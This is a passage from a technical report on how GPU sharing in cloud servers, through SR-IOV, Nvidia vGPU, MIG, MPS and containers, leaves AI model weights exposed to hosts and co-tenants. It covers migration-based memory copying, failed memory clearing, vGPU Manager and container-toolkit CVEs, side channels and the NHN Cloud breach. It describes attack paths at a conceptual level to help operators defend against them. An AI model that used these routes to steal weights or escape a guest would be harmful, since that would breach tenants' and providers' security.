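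A Linux kernel source file describes a two-level form of the table that covers up to 128 GB. The driver uses a form with more levels starting with graphics version 12.60, the version in Intel's Data Center GPU Max series.

The GuC schedules guests according to limits that the host driver sets. Documentation in the Linux kernel (2025) describes three settings:

- The execution quantum is the length of a guest's turn in milliseconds.
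- The preemption timeout limits how long the GPU waits for a guest's work to stop when the turn ends.
- The priority affects when a guest gets its turn. At low priority, the default, a guest gets one only if it has work waiting. At normal priority it gets a turn whether or not it has work.

The first two settings default to zero, meaning no limit. An operator whose customers don't trust each other should set both, since a guest with an unlimited turn could starve the others. Normal priority wastes some compute time, but it may also reveal less about how busy a neighbor is, because an idle guest's turn doesn't pass to another guest.

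Intel's SR-IOV support is still changing. In February 2026, Linux 7.0 added a setting that lets an administrator choose how much GPU memory each virtual function gets and, on cards that allow it, change the amount later. Intel's October 2025 patches for moving a running guest to another server cover Panther Lake, a laptop processor with built-in graphics, and Battlemage, a generation of separate graphics cards. They don't enable migration on the older Flex and Max data center cards.

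### What the host driver can do to a guest

The physical function's driver has broad power over every guest on the card. Some of its powers threaten only availability, but others can expose the weights.

| Power | How the host uses it | Possible effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Assign and reclaim memory | Sets the size and location of each guest's share | Another guest may receive memory that still holds them |
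| Stop or pause | Halts a guest's GPU work | They stay in memory, but the model can't run |
| Reset | Restarts one virtual function or the whole card | The guest may have to reload them |
| Change firmware | Loads code that schedules or separates guests | Vulnerable firmware may let another guest reach them |
| Connect GPUs | Sets which AMD cards share memory with each other | Another card may be able to read them |
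| Copy memory | Saves a guest's share to main memory and restores it | The host can steal or alter them |

The host's documented ability to copy a guest's GPU memory comes from live migration, which has to move everything in that memory to another server along with the guest. In *vfio/xe*, Winiarski (2025) proposed 26 patches that let Intel's host driver save and restore a virtual function's state. VFIO can then retrieve or replace the data with ordinary read and write calls.

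A patch by Winiarski in *drm/xe/pf* saves and restores a guest's GPU memory. To save it, the host driver looks up the guest's share and tells the GPU to copy up to 512 MB of it into a buffer in the host's main memory. The driver waits for the copy to finish, queues the buffer for VFIO to read, and repeats until it reaches the end of the share. To restore the memory, the driver checks that the data fits within the guest's share and writes it to the GPU.

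A share of 24 GB takes 48 such chunks. At 20 GB per second, a plausible speed for a modern PCIe link, the host would copy the whole share, including the weights in plaintext, in a little over a second, compared with hours for a host that reads a card's memory four bytes at a time.

The driver makes these copies only while the virtual function is paused, and the guest may notice the short pause. Winiarski notes that current hardware can't track which pages change during a copy. A malicious host could modify the driver to skip the pause. The copy of the guest's working data might then be inconsistent, but the weights would be intact because they don't change while a model is being served.

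AMD's tools give the host less obvious access to a guest's GPU memory. AMD documents commands that change partition modes, reset the GPU and clear a virtual function's memory, but none that read that memory. The lack of a documented read command is weak protection against a malicious host, which could shut down the guest, leave its GPU memory uncleared, and assign the same range to a guest of its own to read what remains.

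Clearing can also fail by accident. AMD's April 2025 release note lists as a known issue that the library call for clearing a virtual function's memory didn't clear it. An operator that relied on the call between customers could have left one customer's weights in memory for the next, unless a reset or another step removed them. The bug is especially serious because the call is meant to let the host enforce cleanup without trusting either guest.

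### Messages from the guest

A guest can't do everything through its virtual function, so it needs a channel to the host driver or the GPU's firmware. A malicious guest can use that channel to attack them.

AMD's drivers exchange some information through structures in GPU memory. Zhang's structure definitions include the locations of firmware and of records about faulty memory pages, as well as how often the guest should update its own message. The guest fills in the size and version number at the start of that message. If the host driver trusted a false size, it could read or write past the end of a buffer. It could also use an unchecked value if it checked a value in shared memory and then read it again after the guest had changed it. A checksum helps detect accidental corruption, but a malicious guest can compute a valid one for a malicious message.

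The host driver still handles some requests while the model runs. A virtual function on an AMD card doesn't receive certain hardware error reports directly, so the guest's driver requests them from the host. AMD's guest driver limits how often it sends these requests, but a customer with administrator rights in the guest can replace that driver, so the host has to enforce its own limit.

On Intel's cards, guests send many of their requests to the shared GuC firmware. Intel's design proposal, discussed in *drm/doc/rfc* (Vivi, 2023), included thresholds for page faults, engine resets, and the time the firmware spent on a guest's messages and interrupts. If a guest exceeded a threshold, the host could stop its virtual function until a reset. The proposal left this monitoring off by default. Tvrtko Ursulin, who reviewed it, asked whether monitoring had a disadvantage, since it seemed natural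 to want to notice such events.

These thresholds mainly help against guests that overload the card. A guest that exploits a parsing error may need only one message, so a limit on message volume wouldn't catch it. Code size is a rough guide to how many errors there might be, and Winiarski's migration series alone added 3,892 lines across 46 files. Most of those lines don't process messages from guests, but they run in the host kernel or support code that does.

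### Compared with passthrough

The hypervisor can harm a guest as much under SR-IOV as under passthrough, and SR-IOV also requires the guest to trust the host GPU driver. If several guests share the card, each also depends on the GPU's internal partitions and on the code that handles the other guests' messages.

The difference is clearest on a server where each guest has a whole card. AMD's instructions for Kubernetes, a system for managing workloads across many servers, let an operator either pass through the physical function or install GIM and pass through a virtual function. If the operator passes through the physical function, a hostile guest has no host GPU driver to attack. A flaw in GIM, however, could give a guest with a virtual function control of the host kernel, and from there the guest could reach others on the server's other GPUs.

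A virtual function is safer than passthrough for the next customer who rents the card. A passthrough guest controls the full device and can try to change its firmware, whereas a virtual function exposes fewer registers and leaves the card's administration to the host. The host driver can also reset and clear the guest's share of the GPU without relying on the departing customer's software. An operator that rents whole GPUs to a quick succession of unknown customers may reasonably prefer virtual functions for these reasons. The added host driver is harder to justify on security grounds for a developer that keeps the same eight GPUs for months.

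## What does Nvidia vGPU require of the host?

SR-IOV gives each guest its own identity on PCIe but leaves the vendor to divide up the GPU. Nvidia does much of that work in a host program called the vGPU Manager. It sets each guest's share of GPU memory, handles requests that a guest can't carry out itself, and can copy a guest's whole share to a file or another server. A developer that serves a model on a vGPU has to trust this program with the weights.

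Nvidia lets an operator give one guest a fraction of a card, a whole card or several cards. A whole-card vGPU looks much like passthrough to the guest, and no other tenant uses the GPU. Operators may still prefer a vGPU because they can monitor the card from the host, suspend the guest, or move the guest while it runs. But passthrough bypasses the vGPU Manager, as Nvidia notes, so the developer has to trust less host software.

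### How a guest gets and uses its share

On a Linux host, the vGPU Manager is a background service that works with Nvidia's main GPU driver and a small kernel module that connects the driver to VFIO. In a 2018 example in Red Hat's *Managing NVIDIA vGPU devices*, the main driver uses about 14.3 MB of kernel memory and the connecting module uses 45 KB. Most of the privileged code is therefore the ordinary GPU driver, which passthrough keeps off the host.

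An administrator chooses a vGPU type, which fixes the amount of GPU memory. The manager reserves that amount on the card until someone destroys the vGPU, so a guest can't use memory that other guests have reserved but left idle. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* reports that shares of Nvidia's A10, a 24 GB card, commonly range from 4 to 12 GB. At 2 bytes per parameter, a 4 GB share holds at most 2 billion parameters and a 12 GB share at most 6 billion.

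The guest then boots and loads Nvidia's guest driver, which treats the vGPU much like a physical card. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Software User Guide*, the driver accesses the GPU directly for work where speed matters. For management operations, it sends requests to the vGPU Manager, which carries them out.

A served model spends nearly all its time on the direct path. The guest's driver queues the matrix multiplications, and the GPU runs them without the manager handling each one. Management requests are rarer, so their extra delay hardly affects performance. They matter more for security, because each one goes to a privileged program on the host, and the customer can replace the guest driver that sends it.

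### From mediated devices to virtual functions

Nvidia has used two main designs for connecting a vGPU to a guest. On cards older than the Ampere generation, which don't support SR-IOV, the host software creates a mediated device, a virtual device that a host driver presents to the guest through VFIO. The driver handles some of the guest's accesses in software and lets others go straight to the card.

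All the mediated devices on an older card share its single PCIe identity, so the IOMMU can't distinguish one guest's DMA from another's. The host software has to make sure that the GPU, when working for a guest, uses only that guest's main memory. If the software enters a wrong address in a guest's GPU page tables, that guest may be able to read another guest's main memory, and the IOMMU won't block the access.

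Since Ampere, each vGPU has had its own SR-IOV virtual function, so the IOMMU can use a separate table for each guest. Nvidia describes this as full IOMMU protection for the virtual machines. As on other SR-IOV cards, the IOMMU doesn't protect the weights in GPU memory.

The term "mediated device" remained in use after this change. At first, Linux hosts placed a mediated device on top of the virtual function, as Virtuozzo describes. Newer systems can replace that layer with an Nvidia-specific interface, starting with Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.0 and Ubuntu 24.04, according to Nvidia. The new interface changes how Linux sets up the device, but the host still needs the vGPU Manager.

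### What has moved into the GPU's firmware

Some of the manager's work now happens on the card. Nvidia's published source code for its Linux kernel driver includes a command that starts a "vGPU plugin task" on the card's GPU System Processor. The host supplies the virtual function's identity, the vGPU type, and the location and size of the guest's GPU memory. The task can then do work that a host process would otherwise do.

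Nvidia hasn't published a full list of which requests the firmware handles and which still go to the host, and the division may well differ between card generations and software releases. But the host service is clearly still necessary. Nvidia's list of known issues, updated in November 2026, includes a conflict with NovaCore, a newer Linux driver component, that stops the vGPU Manager from starting on Ubuntu 26.04. According to the same list, operators who use Nvidia's open-source kernel modules can't turn off the System Processor's firmware.

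Moving a task into firmware can reduce the amount of host code that reads a guest's messages. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that task first gains control of part of the GPU, and may need another flaw to take over the host. But every guest on the card shares the System Processor, so an attacker who controls it may be able to reach the guests' weights without taking over the host. The host also gives the firmware the location of each guest's memory, and a malicious host can supply a false one.

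### How guests take turns

In the basic form of vGPU, guests share the compute units by time slicing. One guest's programs run for a few milliseconds, then the GPU interrupts them and runs the next guest's. Programs from different guests never run at the same moment. (On cards with MIG, an operator can instead back each vGPU with its own hardware partition.)

If three guests share an A10 equally, each may get a third of the computing time, but its weights stay in GPU memory between turns. Moving them out between turns would be far too slow, because copying 8 GB over PCIe at 20 GB per second takes 0.4 seconds, about as long as 190 turns of 2.1 milliseconds.

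While one guest runs, its neighbors' weights sit in plaintext in the same memory chips, and only address translation and the card's partitions keep that guest from reaching them. The GPU also has to clear or separate the smaller stores that successive guests use. Jin and colleagues showed that this separation is incomplete, because traces left in the address-translation caches reveal something about a neighbor's activity.

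Operators can choose among three scheduling policies, which Nvidia's *Scheduling Policies* compares.

| Policy | Each guest's share of time | If another guest is idle or shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| Best effort (default) | Varies with demand | Busy guests use the spare time |
| Equal share | Equal for all running guests | An idle guest keeps its share, but the others gain if it shuts down |
| Fixed share | Set by the vGPU type or its share of memory | The other guests' shares stay the same |

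For example, up to three 8 GB vGPUs of one type fit on an A10. Under fixed share, each gets a third of the computing time even if it is the only one running.

With equal or fixed share, an operator can set the length of a turn. In Nvidia's *Changing Scheduling Behavior for Time-Sliced vGPUs and MIG-Backed, Time-Sliced vGPUs*, a sample configuration allows 1 to 30 milliseconds. The default scheduling frequency is 480 Hz with fewer than eight vGPUs on the card and 960 Hz with eight or more. At 480 Hz, a turn lasts 2.083 milliseconds. In a sample log with three guests, each guest gets a turn about every 6.2 milliseconds.

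The GPU can't always stop a program exactly on time, so the scheduler keeps a running total of how far each guest has overrun. It shortens the guest's next turn as follows:

next turn = normal turn − accumulated overrun ÷ averaging factor

In Nvidia's log, one guest had overrun by a total of 2.764 milliseconds, and the averaging factor was 33. The scheduler therefore cut 0.084 milliseconds from the guest's next turn, leaving 2.000 milliseconds. It also subtracts the same 0.084 milliseconds from the accumulated overrun, so the guest gives the time back gradually.

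These policies were designed for performance, but they also affect what guests can learn about each other. Under best effort, a guest's speed depends on how busy its neighbors are, so it can estimate their load by timing its own work. Equal and fixed share weaken that signal but don't remove it, partly because they apply only to the main graphics and compute engine. The card's other engines support only best effort. None of the policies determines whether one guest can read another's memory.

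### Why every guest depends on the manager

The GPU enforces memory boundaries between time-sliced vGPUs, but host software sets those boundaries. Nvidia says these vGPUs have "strong hardware memory and fault isolation," which is a reasonable description of how the GPU responds when one guest's program tries to read another's memory. If the host gives two guests overlapping memory, however, the GPU will let each of them read the other's weights.

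The manager must also keep track of memory after a guest leaves. When an operator destroys a vGPU, the host software or the firmware must clear its memory before a new vGPU can use it. An error in this shared software could leave many customers' data in memory.

| Host component | Its job under vGPU | What happens to the weights if it is malicious or broken |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor and QEMU | Hold the guest's main memory and connect the vGPU | They can read the weights as they load |
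| Nvidia's host driver | Controls the physical card | It can map any guest's GPU memory |
| vGPU Manager | Creates vGPUs and handles guests' requests | It can copy the weights or let another guest reach them |
| GPU firmware | Manages the card and handles some guest requests | It can break the separation between guests |
| Migration tools and storage | Send or keep saved copies of guests | They can expose a complete copy |

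The host also decides which customers share a card. According to Nvidia, Citrix's XenServer hypervisor by default fills one GPU with vGPUs before it uses the next, while VMware's ESXi spreads them across GPUs. An administrator can change either default. On a half-empty server, a guest with the same vGPU type might therefore have a GPU to itself under ESXi but share one with other customers under XenServer.

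Other host settings control how much a guest can observe. Debuggers and performance profilers are off by default, and the operator has to enable them separately for each virtual machine. A profiler can make it easier for a guest to detect the effects of other guests on shared hardware, so a developer who doesn't want neighboring guests to have profilers also has to rely on the operator to leave them off.

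### Suspend, resume and live migration

Suspending a guest, an ordinary vGPU feature, gives the host a complete copy of the guest's weights. Nvidia explains that when an operator suspends a guest, the host stops it and saves its whole state to disk, including its GPU memory. The host can then use the GPU for something else. To resume the guest, the host loads the state back into main memory and GPU memory, and the guest continues where it stopped.

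On Linux, the administrator does this with one command, which writes the state to a file on the host. A guest with 64 GB of main memory and an 8 GB vGPU has up to 72 GB of state to save. The file must include the GPU page tables or equivalent information, because the guest's programs couldn't resume without it. Someone who stole the file could use that information to put the pages of weights back in order.

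Encrypting the guest's disk doesn't protect the weights here, because the saved state contains them in decrypted form, possibly along with the disk key. Nvidia's instructions for suspending a guest on Linux don't include a step for encrypting the saved-state file. An operator can store the file on an encrypted disk, but the host then holds that disk's key.

The copied weights may also remain in storage long after the developer stops renting the GPU if the operator forgets to delete the file or a backup system copies it. The developer can't detect such a file from inside its guest.

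Live migration sends the state to another server instead of saving it to disk. The guest keeps running for most of the process and stops for what Nvidia calls "seconds of stun time." Both servers need the same type of GPU, the same setting for error-correcting memory, and the same layout of links between GPUs. The time depends on the amount of GPU memory. For migration with XenServer, Nvidia recommends a 10-gigabit network, which can carry 8 GB in about 6.4 seconds at full speed, or 80 GB in just over a minute.

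Nvidia's Linux example uses libvirt, a common toolkit for managing virtual machines, and connects to the destination through an encrypted SSH tunnel. The tunnel protects the commands between the two servers, but the guest's memory normally travels over a separate connection between the QEMU processes. That connection is unencrypted unless the administrator turns on encryption for it, so someone who follows the example as written could send the weights across the data center's network in plaintext.

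Encryption in transit, if the operator turns it on, protects against eavesdroppers on the network but not against either host. The source reads the plaintext before encrypting it, and the destination has to decrypt it to run the guest. A developer therefore has to trust every server that might receive its guest, including any with weaker security than the original.

On VMware's vSphere, migration fails with an error until an administrator enables it. Nvidia also disables migration for guests that use debuggers, profilers or unified memory, a feature that lets programs treat CPU and GPU memory as a single space. Blocking migration mainly prevents careless copies of the weights. It doesn't protect them from a malicious host, which controls all of these settings and can read GPU memory through its own driver.

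Restoring a guest is also risky because the manager on the destination host has to interpret saved state, part of which the guest produced. A mistake could let a malicious guest attack that host. There is no public example of such an attack on vGPU, but the code is complicated enough to fail in less serious ways. For example, Nvidia lists a problem in releases 20.0 to 20.2 in which deep learning programs might fail with memory errors after migration.

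### When a guest attacks the manager

So far, the host has been the threat. A co-tenant can become just as dangerous if it finds a flaw in the manager.

Nvidia disclosed such a flaw, CVE-2025-23284, in August 2025. A malicious guest could cause a stack buffer overflow in the vGPU Manager, according to the entry in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. In this kind of error, a program copies more data into a buffer than fits, and the excess overwrites nearby memory. That memory often includes the address of the code the program will run next, so an attacker who controls the excess may be able to take over the program. Nvidia lists code execution, information disclosure and data tampering among the possible results.

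If the attack succeeds, the guest's code runs with the manager's privileges. The attacker could then use the host's driver to map another guest's GPU memory and copy the weights, without defeating the page tables or the IOMMU. The attacker might also be able to take over the rest of the host, including guests on other GPUs.

Nvidia scored the flaw at 7.8 out of 10, assuming that the damage stays within the security boundary of the vulnerable software. That assumption is hard to reconcile with a guest running code on the host, because the boundary is meant to keep guests out of the host. Changing only this assumption raises the score to 8.8. A related flaw, CVE-2025-23285, let a guest access global resources that the manager should have protected, but GCVE lists only denial of service as a consequence.

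More flaws became public in May 2026. Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (May 2026)* (2026), a page for its vulnerability scanner, lists CVE-2026-24200, in which the manager can keep using stack memory after releasing it. An attacker who puts new data in that memory at the right moment may be able to control what the manager does next. Possible results again include code execution and information disclosure.

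Tenable refers only to "an attacker" in its description of CVE-2026-24200, without specifying whether the attack can start inside a guest. A guest is a plausible starting point because the manager handles guests' requests, but some flaws in host software require an account on the host. The same release fixed CVE-2026-24187, another use of released memory, which Tenable scores at 8.8.

Nvidia's bulletin of September 30, 2026 covered 114 flaws, 98 in its GPU drivers and 16 in vGPU software. The most serious, CVE-2026-47574, is in the vGPU Manager for Linux and scored 9.9, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026). Under version 3.1 of the scoring formula, which Nvidia used for the 2025 flaw, a flaw can score above 9.8 only if an attack can affect something beyond the vulnerable component. For a vGPU Manager, that could be the host or its other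 guests.

HardverFokusz.hu counts 76 high-severity and 37 medium-severity flaws in the whole bulletin. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) counts 63 high and 35 medium among the driver flaws. By subtraction, the 16 vGPU flaws were one critical, 13 high and two medium. The driver flaws also matter to vGPU customers, because the host runs that driver. Some of these were in firmware, so moving the manager's tasks onto the card doesn't protect them from ordinary programming errors.

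Updating the vGPU manager can be difficult while customers are using the card, because the operator may need to reload the host driver or restart the server. Moving guests elsewhere first is one of the main uses of live migration, so a security update could lead the host to copy every guest's weights across the network. Rolling back is also difficult. Nvidia warns that a guest suspended under release 20.0 can't resume under 19.4.

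### What is known about attacks

No public report describes an attacker using any of these vGPU Manager flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of CVE-2025-23284, but it made that assessment three days after the flaw became public. heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed*, which covered Nvidia's fix for another flaw in the manager later in 2025, also mentioned no known attacks. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because a guest that copied another guest's model weights through the manager might leave few traces, and customers can't inspect the host for them.

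On December 6, 2026, however, the South Korean provider NHN Cloud announced that attackers had used flaws in Nvidia GPU drivers to break into containers in its Gwangju region and install malware. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) dates the first recorded attempt to November 29. NHN Cloud also found signs of communication with outside addresses involving customer machines on a compromised hypervisor.

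The company runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, according to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach*. It hasn't named the flaws or the driver version, or confirmed any theft of personal data. Nothing published so far shows that the vGPU Manager was involved, and there is no report of stolen model weights.

How the attacker got from the containers to the hypervisor is also unclear. NHN Cloud disabled the interface of a compromised management tool and revoked access rights that it believed had leaked. The attacker may therefore have used a driver flaw to get into a container and then reached the hypervisor with stolen credentials. Passthrough would prevent the attacker from reaching the host's GPU driver, but it wouldn't stop someone who could log in to the systems that manage the host.

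## What does Multi-Instance GPU separate, and what do its tenants still share?

With time-sliced vGPUs, tenants take turns on the same compute units while all their weights stay in the same memory chips. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the chip into instances, each with its own compute units and its own route to its own part of GPU memory, so tenants can run at the same time. Nvidia introduced MIG with the A100 in 2020 and a second generation, also designed to support confidential computing, with the H100 in 2022.

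Whether MIG tenants share a driver depends on whether the operator gives the instances to containers or to virtual machines. Containers all call one driver in the host's kernel, so a flaw in that driver can expose every instance on the card. If each tenant has a virtual machine with its own driver, the same flaw usually gives an attacker control only of their own guest.

### What each instance receives

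When a GPU program reads a weight that isn't in a compute unit's own small cache, the request travels over the crossbar, an on-chip network, to one slice of the larger L2 cache. On an undivided GPU, all compute units share the L2 cache. If the slice doesn't have the data, a memory controller fetches it from the memory chips over a DRAM channel. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, describes how MIG gives each instance its own hardware for every step: compute units, crossbar ports, L2 slices, memory controllers and DRAM channels.

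With page tables alone, a program can't read another program's memory, but the two still compete for cache space and bandwidth. Under MIG, a busy tenant can't push another tenant's weights out of the L2 cache, because the two use different slices.

Gu, Levine and colleagues confirmed on an H100 that programs in one instance couldn't displace another instance's data from the L2 cache. They also ran a nearly idle program in one instance under Nvidia's profiler while a second instance issued a stream of reads, writes and atomic operations (which read and update a value in one step). The profiler showed no effect on the first instance. But some operations that involve the driver, such as starting a new GPU program, left a trace that a tenant in another instance could detect. That tenant can learn something from the trace but can't use it to read the weights directly.

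### Dividing an 80 GB card

An operator chooses from a fixed set of instance sizes. Nvidia divides the compute units of an 80 GB H100 into seven shares and its memory into eight, and each instance size combines shares of both. Its name gives the amount of each, so a 3g.40gb instance has three compute shares and 40 GB of memory.

One valid layout has three tenants. The figures in the cache column are based on the assumption that the card's 50 MB of L2 cache is divided in the same proportions as its memory, and those in the last column leave no room for anything but weights.

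| Instance | Compute shares | Memory | L2 cache | Most parameters at 2 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3g.40gb | 3 of 7 | 40 GB | 25 MB | 20 billion |
| 2g.20gb | 2 of 7 | 20 GB | 12.5 MB | 10 billion |
| 2g.20gb | 2 of 7 | 20 GB | 12.5 MB | 10 billion |

A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB, so it fits in either of the smaller instances and leaves about 4 GB for the text being processed. A model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 GB, so it needs the larger instance. If the operator creates seven of the smallest instances, each has 10 GB, and the eighth memory share goes unused.

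The fixed sizes can also waste computing power. If the tenant in the 40 GB instance is idle, the other two can't borrow its compute units. VG and PS note that an operator has to stop any running work before changing the layout, which makes it hard to adjust the instances as demand changes.

An administrator can also subdivide a GPU instance into what Nvidia calls compute instances, which have separate compute units but share the GPU instance's memory and L2 cache. MIG therefore doesn't partition memory between two customers whose compute instances are in the same GPU instance. A provider that promises MIG isolation should give each customer a full GPU instance.

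### What the instances still share

All the instances share the card's one PCIe link, so they can slow each other down when they load weights from main memory, and MIG isn't guaranteed to prevent this. When the instances go to containers, they also share one PCIe identity, so the host's driver has to keep their DMA separate, as it does for vGPUs on cards without SR-IOV.

Instances also share some of the hardware for address translation. Researchers have found that they can share the caches of recent translations. As under time-sliced vGPU, this may reveal a neighbor's activity, but not its model weights.

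On Nvidia's GH200, which joins a Grace CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module, the instances also share a set of hardware counters. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, and the counters track how often it reads each region. By default, a counter notifies the driver after 256 reads, and the driver moves the data into GPU memory, where access is faster.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) tested whether MIG divides these counters among instances. One process read a page 254 times and paused. A second process then read many pages of its own, after which the first read its original page twice more. Those two reads would have caused the driver to move the page if the counter had kept its value. Once the second process had used about 360 to 380 pages, the move often did not happen, because the hardware had reassigned the counter. The result was the same whether or not the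 two processes were in separate MIG instances.

Sharing the GPU's firmware is a more serious risk. As under vGPU, one GPU System Processor manages the whole card, so a tenant that took control of that processor might be able to change the partition or reach another tenant's memory.

The host's driver creates the instances and can remove them. MIG therefore does not protect against a malicious administrator or an intruder who takes over the host, because both control that driver.

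### Instances in containers

A program in a container runs GPU work by calling Nvidia's libraries, which send requests through device files to Nvidia's driver in the host's kernel. All containers on the server share this driver, even if each has its own MIG instance.

The host also controls which instance a container can open. On Linux, the driver creates device files for each instance, and the software that starts the container makes the right ones available inside it. If that software exposes the wrong files, a tenant may be able to run programs in its neighbor's instance. Page tables would still separate the two tenants' memory, but the tenants would no longer be in separate hardware partitions.

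Nvidia's driver is a large target for a malicious tenant. Quarkslab, a security company, found two bugs in the open-source version of Nvidia's Linux kernel modules. A process without administrator rights could exploit them to read and write kernel memory. The bugs were in the main driver and in the module that manages memory shared between the CPU and GPU. Both modules accept requests through device files, most of which ordinary users can open.

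A container with a GPU normally needs access to the same kind of device files, so a malicious tenant could plausibly use such bugs to attack the host. After gaining control of the kernel, the attacker could read weights from other containers' main memory, or use the driver to read them from other MIG instances without having to defeat the hardware partition.

Containers do have one advantage over passthrough. A container tenant can't replace the host's driver unless it first breaks out of the container, so the operator can rely on that driver to clear GPU memory between customers.

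### Instances in virtual machines

An operator can instead attach each MIG instance to a virtual machine as a MIG-backed vGPU. As with other vGPUs on recent cards, each guest then has its own kernel, Nvidia driver and IOMMU table. A tenant that exploits its own driver still needs a second flaw, in the vGPU Manager, the hypervisor or the firmware, to reach another tenant.

eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* describes CVE-2025-33219, an integer overflow in Nvidia's Linux kernel driver that could let an attacker run code with higher privileges. Tenants on a container host all share the kernel that contains this driver, but a tenant in a virtual machine has its own copy and is still inside the guest after exploiting it.

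CVE-2025-33220 was a flaw in the vGPU Manager that could let a malicious guest escape to the hypervisor. It wouldn't affect a server that runs only containers, because such a server doesn't need the vGPU Manager. Virtual machines remove one direct route to the host kernel but add another privileged program that can have vulnerabilities.

MIG can also run inside a guest that has the whole GPU by passthrough. This suits a developer who wants to divide their own card among several small models. But if strangers used the instances through containers in that guest, they would all depend on the same guest driver. The virtual machine would protect the rest of the server, but it wouldn't separate those tenants from each other.

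Grace-based systems may not offer the same choice. Nazaraliyev and colleagues write that containers are currently the only way to give users MIG instances on the GH200, because Nvidia doesn't support vGPU on ARM processors such as Grace. The restriction is in software, so a later Nvidia release could remove it. An operator should check the support list for its exact GPU, hypervisor and software release before assuming that either arrangement is available.

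### Time sharing and Multi-Process Service

Containers can share a GPU without MIG. By default, each program on an Nvidia GPU gets a context, roughly the GPU equivalent of a process, and the contexts take turns much as time-sliced vGPUs do. Page tables separate the programs' memory, but the programs share the L2 cache and memory bandwidth.

Plain time sharing doesn't reserve memory for each container, so one customer can fill most of the card's memory and leave too little for another customer's model. VG and PS describe time slicing as having no isolation guarantees, since a demanding program can slow its neighbors. The page tables still apply, so time slicing doesn't by itself let one program read another's weights.

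Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on the compute units at the same time, which helps when each program is too small to keep the GPU busy by itself. A background service coordinates the programs, and an administrator can limit how much memory and computing capacity each one uses.

Since Nvidia's Volta generation, programs under MPS have had separate GPU address spaces. On earlier generations they shared one, so a faulty program could overwrite another's data. Even on newer GPUs, a serious error in one program can stop others on the same card. Nvidia designed MPS mainly for cooperating programs, such as the parts of a single scientific calculation, so it is a poor choice for customers who don't trust each other.

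Operators can add software limits on top of these methods. HAMi-core, an open-source library, intercepts a program's GPU calls inside its container and can reject requests for more memory than the operator allows. But the tenant may control that container, and a malicious tenant could try to bypass the library and call the driver directly, so these limits aren't a reliable security boundary.

VG and PS compare HAMi-core and their own company's alternative with MIG across 56 measures. However, they derived MIG's scores from specifications and published benchmarks instead of running the tests on MIG instances. Their benchmark can help an operator compare the two software products, but it gives no direct evidence of how well MIG separates hostile tenants.

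| Arrangement | What separates GPU memory | Driver that tenants call | What a serious flaw in that driver can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time sharing in containers | Page tables | The host's driver | The host and all tenants |
| MPS in containers | Page tables | The host's driver | The host and all tenants |
| MIG in containers | Hardware partition and page tables | The host's driver | The host and all tenants |
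| MIG-backed vGPU | Hardware partition and page tables | Each guest's own driver | The attacker's own guest, unless it also escapes |

MIG separates containers on the GPU much better than time sharing does, but they still share the host kernel and driver. A provider that accepts containers from strangers might therefore protect the weights better by putting each customer in a virtual machine than by adding MIG alone.

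### An escape before the GPU does any work

A container tenant may not even need a driver flaw. Containers can't access a GPU by default, so many operators use the Nvidia Container Toolkit to add access. This host software gives each container the GPU's device files and the matching driver libraries at startup. It does some of this through hooks, small programs that run with high privileges during setup.

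*Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (The Hacker News, July 2025) covered CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in some of these hooks that the security company Wiz named NVIDIAScape. An attacker could use it to run code with elevated permissions, and it scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity.

The vulnerable hook accepted settings from the container image. A customer who supplied a malicious image could influence a privileged program on the host before the container's restrictions took full effect. This is serious for AI cloud services because many let customers bring their own images, so a customer could prepare the attack without first breaking into another account.

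If the host ran MIG, an attacker who escaped this way could use the host's driver to reach the other instances. The partition would still separate ordinary GPU programs, but the attacker would control software that manages the partition. In a virtual machine with its own copy of the toolkit, the same escape would reach only the guest's operating system, and the attacker would need another flaw to reach the host.

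BeyondMachines, a security news site, lists version 1.17.8 of the toolkit as the fix. The fix for GPU Operator, Nvidia's software for managing GPUs in Kubernetes, was version 25.3.1. Operators who couldn't update immediately could turn off the vulnerable hook. BeyondMachines knew of no attacks at the time, but warned that the flaw was easy to exploit.

### The NHN Cloud breach

The NHN Cloud breach also began in a container, which the attacker entered through an Nvidia driver flaw. According to KBY Technologies, malware was later found on some hypervisors. 이 (2026) reported in *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중”* that NHN Cloud had isolated the machines the attacker passed through and was notifying affected customers individually.

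NHN Cloud has not published the details needed to judge which GPU arrangement failed. 东方财富网's *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口 韩国云厂商称数据中心遭网络攻击* (2026), a Chinese report on the notice, points out that the company did not identify the flaw, the driver version, the number of affected customers or the attacker. The company also has not disclosed whether the affected containers used MIG.

ThreatRoundup lists five high-severity driver flaws that Nvidia disclosed on September 30, about two months before the first known attempt. It says it is unknown whether the attacker used any of them. NHN Cloud hasn't connected the breach to the Container Toolkit flaws, which are in software separate from the driver.

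The most important missing detail is how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors, which the company hasn't explained. If the container ran directly on a server that also acted as a hypervisor, a flaw in the kernel driver could have given the attacker control of the server and its hypervisor. If the container was inside a virtual machine, the attacker would have needed another way out, such as a hypervisor flaw or stolen credentials. The breach is therefore good evidence that attackers target GPU drivers, but it doesn't show that MIG or a virtual machine's isolation failed.

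The known damage has grown since the first notice. NHN Cloud initially said it had confirmed no leak of personal information. On December 8, NHN Payco, a payment company in the same group, disclosed a leak affecting about 5.7 million users and 360,000 merchants, according to The Korea Times' *Personal info of some 5.7 mil. digital wallet service users breached* (2026). Some of the data included resident registration numbers and identity photos. Payco said key information was encrypted and that the attacker hadn't obtained the decryption keys.

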